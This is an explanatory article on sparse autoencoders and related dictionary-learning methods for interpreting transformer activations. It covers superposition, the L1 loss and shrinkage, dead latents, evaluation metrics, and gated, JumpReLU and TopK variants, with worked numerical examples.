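# Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders: dictionary learning on the internals of neural networks

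## Activations, features and superposition

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are tools for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. As a neural network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that people can't understand by looking at them. Each method learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites such a list as a sum of a few of these directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something people can name, such as text in French or a mention of a particular city. They mostly apply these methods to transformers, the design behind current language models.

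### What a transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into a prediction of the next token.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for a given token it computes a weight for each token it can look at, and brings over a mix of what it finds there, in proportion to the weights. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms the vector it finds. Neither part overwrites anything. Both add their output to the vector that was already there, as the equations in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, make plain:

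$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the equations omit some normalisation steps that rescale it. The running sum is called the residual stream. After layer 10, it is the token's original vector plus the outputs of ten attention parts and ten MLP layers. This makes a transformer easier to analyse, because we can examine what each part added.

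Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. The original transformer used the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds it to the layer's output. An MLP layer typically has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions.

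From here on, an activation means the vector the network computes at one place for one token. The place may be the residual stream after some layer, the neurons inside an MLP layer, or the output of that layer. A text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations at each place.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A natural first step in interpreting a network is to collect the inputs that activate a single neuron most and see what they have in common. Sometimes this works well. Image models, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. A neuron that responds to one thing is called monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

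The observation predates today's language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to Nguyen and colleagues, who described "multifaceted" neurons in 2016, and to Olah and colleagues, who in 2017 reported a neuron in an image model that fired for two types of animal face and for car bodies. Neuroscientists call a similar idea mixed selectivity.

It is hard to measure how polysemantic a network is. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that were most active for each class of text in a dataset. The sets for the two classes of the IMDB film-review dataset overlapped by more than 60%. But two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%, and both classes consist of film reviews, so a perfectly monosemantic neuron for film vocabulary would count as shared. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*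 (2026) identifies another confound. Inputs that seem to involve two concepts may contain the same word in two senses, and a neuron that just detects the word will then look polysemantic.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more careful study of neurons by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who trained simple classifiers that could use only a handful of neurons in the Pythia family of language models. In the middle layers, single neurons responded to contexts such as French text. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the early layers, information was spread across neurons. Individual neurons responded to a particular compound word and to a number of unrelated phrases, but the sum of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly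 from the other word combinations in the data.

The residual stream has no neurons to read. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated every vector in the stream and applied the opposite rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would compute exactly what it did before, even though every coordinate would have changed its meaning. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything. The neurons inside an MLP layer differ because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. This gives features some tendency to align with neurons, though evidently not enough to make them do so reliably.

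### Features as directions

If the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, the usual alternative is the feature, a property that the network represents. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining it as any property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define it as a structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and, when changed, affects the model's behaviour.

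The linear representation hypothesis gives that structure a simple form. It holds that a feature corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of the directions of the features present:

$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on this token. The familiar example comes from word vectors, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". There is also an argument from how networks work. Most of what a layer does is take weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in a single step. A property stored in some more convoluted way would take several layers to read.

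A good deal of evidence supports the weaker version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions. Simple classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change a model's behavior in a predictable way. The stronger version, that all features are directions, is probably false, since researchers have found some that lie along curves or circles. Sparse dictionaries are based on the assumption that enough of the important features are directions.

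### More features than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. A language model can presumably use far more properties than that, given how many people, places, grammatical constructions and programming idioms occur in text. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than $n$ features by giving them overlapping directions. In high dimensions the overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A vector of modest length can therefore represent a huge number of features if the network tolerates some interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

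Elhage and colleagues built a tiny network to see whether training would actually produce such an arrangement. The network had to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a learned offset. In the synthetic data, each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training error weighted some features more heavily than others.

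With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

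A variant of the experiment, with ten features and a hidden vector of five ReLU neurons, connects superposition to polysemantic neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. Once the rate fell to about 8%, every neuron represented more than one. At rates in between, the network contained both kinds of neurons, as real models do. These results come from the best of a thousand training runs at each setting, so they are better evidence of which solutions are optimal than of which ones training typically finds.

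### Three features in a plane

An example from Shi and colleagues illustrates the mechanism with three features in a plane. Each feature's direction is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. Taking the dot product of an activation with a feature's arrow reads off that feature. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

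Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The activation is then the first arrow, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first reading is correct and the other two are interference. Because the interference is negative, a ReLU sets it to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0 even though the three features share two dimensions.

When the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features show up, but at half their true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activation is the zero vector, the same as when no feature is present, so no method can tell these two cases apart from the activation.

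How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active half the time, independently of the others, then 57% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, and the readings are usually wrong. If each is active 1% of the time, the figure is about 1%. Sparsity makes sharing possible, and language seems to be sparse in this way, since most tokens have nothing to do with any particular person or topic.

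The ReLU is essential here too. Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, with two on-off features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A readout with a ReLU fails only when both features are on. When each is on 1% of the time, this readout recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout recovers 50%, and making the features rarer does not help. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, can therefore do badly on a feature that the activation contains.

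In larger arrangements, some overlaps are positive, and a ReLU alone will not remove the interference they cause. A negative offset $b$ can push small positive interference below zero, but it also shrinks the true readings.

### How well established is superposition?

Superposition is established in toy networks, where one can inspect the directions, but it is still a hypothesis for language models, as Barez and colleagues say. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their result would carry over to real networks.

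Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they first appear, because they can arise in other ways. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions don't overlap and there are as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found another cause in small networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. The random weights at the start of training can happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then cause that neuron to keep representing both.

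The three-neuron code for compound words in Pythia is harder to explain by rotation or accident. But the superposition hypothesis claims that there are more features than dimensions, and the study did not try to count features. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition.

Dictionary methods do not require superposition. They need activations to be at least approximately sparse sums of directions, and Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Superposition is the reason for making the dictionary so large. Older techniques such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they must miss some features if the features outnumber the dimensions.

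### The sparse coding problem

To find the directions from activations alone is an instance of an older mathematical problem. Given a vector $x$, find a matrix $D$ and a vector $z$ such that

$$x \approx Dz, \quad \text{with few non-zero entries in } z$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and they usually far outnumber the dimensions of $x$. Each entry of $z$ is the amount of one direction to use. The number of non-zero entries in $z$ is called L0.

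The three arrows show why the sparsity condition is needed. The activation for "first feature only" equals $Dz$ with $z = (1, 0, 0)$. But because the arrows sum to zero, adding the same amount to every entry of $z$ leaves the activation unchanged, so $(2, 1, 1)$ and $(3, 2, 2)$ fit just as well. Choosing the $z$ with the fewest non-zero entries recovers the right answer. It would give the wrong answer if all three features had been active, since $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$ give the same activation and the second is sparser. Sparse coding therefore assumes that only a few features are usually active at once.

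Sparse decomposition first succeeded with images. In 1996 Olshausen and Field decomposed photographs of natural scenes into sparse sums of learned patterns and found a surprisingly close match with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eye sees. Signal processing engineers were working on the same kind of decomposition in those years, independently of any research on the brain.

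In 2018 Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding, which had earlier been used on images, to word vectors. They showed that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its separate senses, weighted by how common each sense is. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformer activations in 2021. In 2022 Sharkey and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate features in superposition, and most later work also uses them. The classical algorithms search for a new $z$ for every $x$, which is too slow for the number of activations a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder instead trains the dictionary together with a small network, the encoder, that computes $z$ in one pass.

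Each unit of such a dictionary is called a latent. It has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector, which is its column of $D$ and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the useful distinction between something the network represents (a feature) and something produced by training a dictionary (a latent). Whether the two match is an empirical question. The methods in the table differ in where their latents read from and what they reconstruct.

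| Method | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | The activation at one place | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one layer, usually an MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or several models, combined into one set of latents | Each of those activations, with a separate decoder vector for each |
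| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The residual stream at every layer, with each latent reading at one layer | The MLP outputs, with each latent contributing to its own layer and all later ones |

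## The standard sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a language model's stored activations, and training it does not change the language model's weights. Most of the details below describe the version in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

### From activation to loss

The first step is to run the model on a large body of text and save each token's activation at one chosen place in the model. Bricken and colleagues ran theirs on 40 million passages, kept 250 tokens from each and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many kinds of text. They trained on just over 8 billion activations and used each one only once, because they found that repeating data gave worse results.

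Researchers often rescale the activations next, for example by dividing them all by one constant so that their average squared length takes a standard value. The scale matters because the training loss adds a squared error to a penalty that isn't squared. If activations are ten times as large, the squared error grows a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so a penalty weight that suits one layer can be far too weak for a layer with larger activations.

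The autoencoder turns each activation $x$ into a code $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is one latent's encoder vector, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's decoder vector. The autoencoder subtracts the offset $b_{dec}$ from the activation before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the dictionary only has to describe how an activation differs from a typical one. Bricken and colleagues initialized $b_{dec}$ to the geometric median of their data, and found that the autoencoder failed on toy problems without this offset. The other offset, $b_{enc}$, has one entry per latent, and a negative entry acts as a threshold that weak readings don't pass.

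Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets by gradient descent to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over the data. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is simply the sum of the latents' values, since the ReLU keeps them from being negative. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a smaller sum.

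Here is a complete pass with a two-dimensional activation and three latents. Let the decoder vectors be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, all of length 1, and let each encoder vector equal its decoder vector. Let $b_{dec} = (1, 1)$, let every entry of $b_{enc}$ be −0.5, and let $\lambda = 1$. The activation is $x = (3, 1.4)$.

1. Subtracting $b_{dec}$ leaves $(2, 0.4)$.
2. The dot products with the encoder vectors are 2, 0.4 and −1.52. Adding −0.5 gives 1.5, −0.1 and −2.02.
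3. The ReLU turns these into $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$, so one latent is active.
4. Decoding gives $\hat{x} = 1.5 \times (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.5, 1)$.
5. The errors are 0.5 and 0.4, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The penalty is 1.5 and the loss is 1.91.

The code $(2, 0.4, 0)$ uses two latents and would have reconstructed the activation perfectly. But at this setting of $\lambda$, its penalty of 2.4 makes its loss higher than that of the slightly wrong reconstruction from one latent.

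### Why the penalty uses L1

The number of active latents, called L0, should be small, but gradient descent can't minimize it directly. L0 changes only when a latent switches on or off, so small changes to the weights have no effect on it anywhere else, and its gradient there is zero. Searching directly for the sparsest code is also impractical in general, because the exact problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently).

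The L1 norm has a slope of 1 for every active latent, however weak, so the penalty pushes small values all the way to zero. A penalty on the squares of the latents would not, because its slope shrinks as a value approaches zero. L1 also favours codes with fewer latents. If the activation, after subtracting the offset, is $(3, 4)$, two latents along the axes reconstruct it with an L1 norm of 7, while a single latent along $(0.6, 0.8)$ reconstructs it with an L1 norm of 5.

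This preference may sometimes be too strong. Bricken and colleagues found latents for the word "the" in particular kinds of text, such as mathematics, where they had expected one latent for "the" and another for the subject. They thought the penalty might be partly responsible, but also suspected that the model really does represent such combinations.

An L1 penalty on the latents' values can't enforce sparsity by itself, because rescaling can reduce it. Halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's penalty. Repeating this for every latent brings the total penalty arbitrarily close to zero without setting any latent to zero. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) described this scale ambiguity and the usual remedy, fixing every decoder vector at length 1. The alternative is to write the penalty as $\lambda \sum_i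 z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$, where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, so that this rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also distorts the values of the latents that remain active. Take one latent with a decoder vector of length 1, and an activation that contains its direction with strength $a$. The part of the loss that depends on the latent's value $z$ is

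$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero. Otherwise the latent is active and its value is too low by $\lambda/2$, which is why the first latent in the worked example had the value 1.5 when the true strength was 2. Since this error doesn't depend on $a$, it is proportionally larger for weak features. For example, a strength of 0.6 would come out as 0.1. When several overlapping latents are active, the size of the error varies between them.

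*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) quotes a different-looking formula from Wright and Sharkey, in which the shortfall is $cd/2$, where $c$ is the penalty weight and $d$ is the dimension of the activation. It is the same result, but with the squared error averaged over the $d$ dimensions instead of summed.

Shrinkage matters to anyone who uses the latents to edit a model. In the example, subtracting the first latent's contribution removes only 1.5 of a feature whose strength is 2, leaving a quarter of it in place. Shrinkage usually brings no gain in sparsity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the penalty is needed to determine which latents are active, but that it also introduces an unwanted bias in how strongly they fire.

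*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested the derivation's prediction on trained autoencoders. It fixed the decoder and the set of active latents selected by the encoder, then searched for the latent values that minimised the squared error. The values tended to rise in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but not in those that used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents and needs no penalty.

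*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test. Refitting raised the L1 autoencoder's values by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. Some improvement was to be expected, because a search that starts from the encoder's values can only match or beat them, and the TopK autoencoder also improved a little. But only the L1 values rose consistently, which is better evidence of shrinkage than the improved reconstruction.

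One fix is to train a little longer without the penalty. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits* froze the encoder, which preserved the sparsity, and retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for the latents on reconstruction error alone.

### Dead latents and resampling

A latent is dead if its value before the ReLU is negative for every activation in the data. Its output is then always zero, so a small change to its encoder or decoder vector doesn't change the loss. Gradient descent therefore doesn't update either vector, and the latent can stay dead for the rest of training. Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents when, among other things, the learning rate was too high, the batch size was too small or training was too long.

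*Towards Monosemanticity* revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in the first 100,000 of a million training steps, the procedure identified latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, it drew an activation from a large random sample, with probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss on it, so that badly reconstructed activations were more likely to be chosen. It then pointed the latent's encoder and decoder vectors along that activation and set its encoder offset to zero. The new encoder vector had only a fifth of the average length among live latents, so that the latent would fire weakly at first and disturb the others less. The loss still jumped after each round, and resampling too often made training diverge.

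In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that they studied most closely, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of these made sense to a human reader. The number of latents that count as dead therefore depends on how much text one checks. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of his fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder vector, and he could not work out what it detected.

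### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder first by how few latents it uses and how much it preserves. L0, averaged over tokens, measures the former. For the latter, the fraction of variance unexplained compares the autoencoder's errors with those of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

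An FVU of 0.1 means that the reconstruction misses 10% of the variation in the activations.

A second kind of measure puts the reconstruction back into the language model in place of the real activation and checks how well the model still predicts text. The model's loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Loss recovered places the loss with the reconstruction on a scale between two others:

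$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{ablated} - L_{SAE}}{L_{ablated} - L_{original}}$$

where $L_{ablated}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Say the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 5.0. The autoencoder recovers (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 90% of the loss. If zeros had raised the loss to 9.0, the same reconstruction would score 97%. A high percentage may therefore only mean that deleting the activation is catastrophic, and Bricken and colleagues regarded their own percentages as overestimates for this reason.

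Reporting the rise in loss itself avoids the problem. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both this rise and the explained variance for autoencoders trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Increasing the number of active latents per token from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance, but generally brought the model's loss closer to the original. This can happen because reconstruction errors of the same size can affect the model's predictions very differently.

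None of these numbers measures whether the latents are meaningful. Bricken and colleagues tried to measure this with a single score based on the total information in the code and the reconstruction error. But the score could favour autoencoders with hundreds of active latents over sparser ones, and it didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used a combination of reconstruction error, firing rates, toy problems with known answers and reading examples by hand.

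### What a one-step encoder costs

The one-pass encoder is much faster than the search used in classical sparse coding, but its codes can be worse. Statisticians call this approach amortised inference, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all the inputs it processes. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using the encoder instead of the search. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every input.

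O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard encoder is not expressive enough to recover the features exactly, even when a search could. Their theorem applies when the data has more features than dimensions and two or more features are active at once.

The three arrows at 120 degrees illustrate the difficulty. Let each feature be off or on at strength 1, with at most two on. The first feature is then present in three of the possible activations, once alone, once with the second feature, and once with the third. A perfect encoder would need a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b = 1$ for all three. Because the arrows sum to zero, the only solution is $w = 0$ and $b = 1$, which makes the latent equal 1 on every activation, even when the feature is absent. A search can still find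 the correct code, because only one non-negative code with at most two active latents fits each activation exactly.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. Each method had to learn both the directions and the codes. The codes from classical sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the autoencoder's. When they supplied the true directions, the best result came from starting with the autoencoder's code and improving it separately for each input. The encoder itself therefore accounts for part of the loss.

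Results on a real model were less clear-cut. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, one using a standard encoder, one using an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and one using a separate search for each input. GPT-4o then wrote descriptions of 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict which text would activate each latent. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 with the extra layer and about 0.6 with the other two methods. The search did no better than the standard encoder, perhaps because, as they say, they had not tuned it for an experiment of this size. They could not explain why the extra layer helped so much.

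Bricken and colleagues argued for a weak encoder because they worried that a powerful search might extract features from the activations that the model itself can't access. A single layer with a ReLU is much like an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly extract any feature that such an encoder can. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too restrictive, because a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. Their scores don't resolve the disagreement, because a description may perfectly predict when a latent fires even if the model doesn't use the feature. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the latent and seeing how the model's behavior changes.

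### The two studies of 2023

Two studies published within weeks of each other made sparse autoencoders for language models widely known. The first, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), mainly studied the residual streams of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training each dictionary used between 5 and 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

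They had GPT-4 describe each latent from examples, then scored the latent by how well GPT-3.5 predicted its activations from the description. In the early layers, the latents scored well above individual coordinates, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of the smaller model, independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent directions, did about as well, and in the final layer the latents scored little better than any of the alternatives. Scores varied widely between latents. The first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

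Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. If Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should complete the sentence with "Bob". They replaced Bob with another name, ran the larger model on the changed sentence, and copied the values of selected latents from that run into the run on the original sentence. The model's predictions moved towards those for the changed sentence after fewer and smaller edits than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

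However, replacing the activations at layer 2 of the smaller model with their reconstructions raised its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 25 to 40, an increase of 0.47 in the loss. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers beyond the first few. In these later layers, some dictionaries had twice as many latents as neurons, but fewer than half of the latents fired often enough to be scored.

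Bricken and colleagues studied the MLP layer in about the simplest model that has one, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. They had first tried to avoid the problem by training models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each with its own next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects a single context, the model must split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7.

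So they decomposed an ordinary model after training, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, who used the same vector to encode and decode in most experiments, they let the two vectors differ. Latents with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors that pointed further apart, which helps keep one latent from firing in place of another.

The most detailed evidence concerns a few latents chosen because they were easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent is highly active and 25% when it is barely active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to its maximum made the model write Arabic. No neuron matched the latent, and the one most correlated with it responded to a mixture of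 other languages. In a second transformer, trained from a different random start, the closest latent had a correlation of 0.91 with the first.

To see how typical this was, one of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from across each one's activation range, because polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic at their highest activations. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. The main dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents and a weak penalty recovered 94.5%.

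As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a transformer whose weights they had shuffled, which destroyed whatever it had learned. Many of the dictionary's latents each fired on only one particular token. Such latents are easy to describe, and the automated score for how well a description predicts activations had a *higher* median for the shuffled model than for the real one. The real model did better on human scores and on a test of whether the latents' effects on the output matched their descriptions. A dictionary can thus pick up patterns in the text that don't depend on the model's training, and effects on the output are better evidence than predictable activations that it has found something the model uses.

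Researchers have since applied the basic design to much larger models. He et al. trained autoencoders at every layer of Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the same linear encoder and decoder as in 2023. But they replaced the ReLU with a learned threshold for each latent and the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0 itself, training with an approximate gradient. The L0 penalty counts active latents regardless of their size, so it doesn't shrink their values.

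## Ways to enforce sparsity, and the size of the dictionary

The L1 penalty switches most latents off, but it also weakens the ones that stay on. Since 2024, researchers have mostly replaced it with rules that limit which latents fire without penalising how strongly they fire. They still have to choose how many latents should be active on each token and how many the dictionary should contain.

### Gated autoencoders

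In a standard autoencoder, one reading determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* separates the two:

$$\pi = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$$

$$z = \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A latent with a positive gate reading in $\pi$ takes its value from the ReLU, and every other latent is zero. Each row of $W_{mag}$ is the matching row of $W_{gate}$ times a learned positive number, which saves parameters. The two readings therefore use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset.

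The gate jumps from 0 to 1, so gradient descent can't train it directly, for the same reason that it can't minimise L0. The training loss therefore uses the gate readings themselves:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2$$

On its own, the L1 term would push the gate readings down until every gate closed. The last term counters this by penalizing the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from the gate readings alone. The copy is frozen so that these readings, which the L1 term has shrunk, can't distort the decoder vectors. The real reconstruction $\hat{x}$ uses the other set of values, which the L1 term doesn't penalize.

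Running the decoder twice makes each training step use 50% more compute, so the standard autoencoders in the study had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The gated ones still gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction at every place tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. In a small blind study, human raters found the two kinds of latents similarly interpretable. Rescaling the values of a standard autoencoder did not make it perform as well as a gated one, which suggests that the L1 penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions.

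### JumpReLU

Because the two readings share a direction, a gated encoder is equivalent to a single reading with a threshold:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(r) = r \text{ if } r > \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, a reading of 0.4 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.6 stays at 0.6. A standard ReLU with an offset of −0.5 also sets 0.4 to 0, but it reduces 0.6 to 0.1.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024) learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly:

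$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

In the earlier example, a single latent has a decoder vector of length 1, and an activation contains its direction with strength $a$. Keeping the latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $a^2$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Above the threshold, the best value is $a$ itself, with no shrinkage. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 2 stays at 2, whereas the L1 penalty reduces it to 1.5.

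*Jumping Ahead* minimises this count by gradient descent using a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true gradient with an approximation. As the threshold moves, the count for one token jumps, but the average over many tokens changes almost smoothly, with a slope that depends on how many readings lie close to the threshold. The estimator therefore gives each reading a slope of $-1/\varepsilon$ if it falls within a band of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold, and zero otherwise.

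Suppose that 20 of 10,000 readings fall within a band of width 0.01. The average slope is then −(20/10,000)/0.01 = −0.2, so raising the threshold by 0.01 should switch the latent off on about 20 of the 10,000 tokens. The reconstruction error needs a similar estimate, because switching off a latent removes a contribution of about $\theta$ from the reconstruction.

The band width must also be chosen. If it is too narrow, few readings contribute and the estimate is noisy, but if it is too wide, the estimate includes readings that a small change in the threshold would not affect. The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls L0 only indirectly, so McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, used a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the number of active latents and a target. With a strong extra penalty on latents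 that fire often, they could eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK needs no penalty at all. The encoder computes a reading for each latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK autoencoder in 2013, and OpenAI applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Because $k$ sets the number of active latents, it is easy to compare dictionaries at equal sparsity. In a test with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than the standard design at the same L0 and about as well as the gated design.

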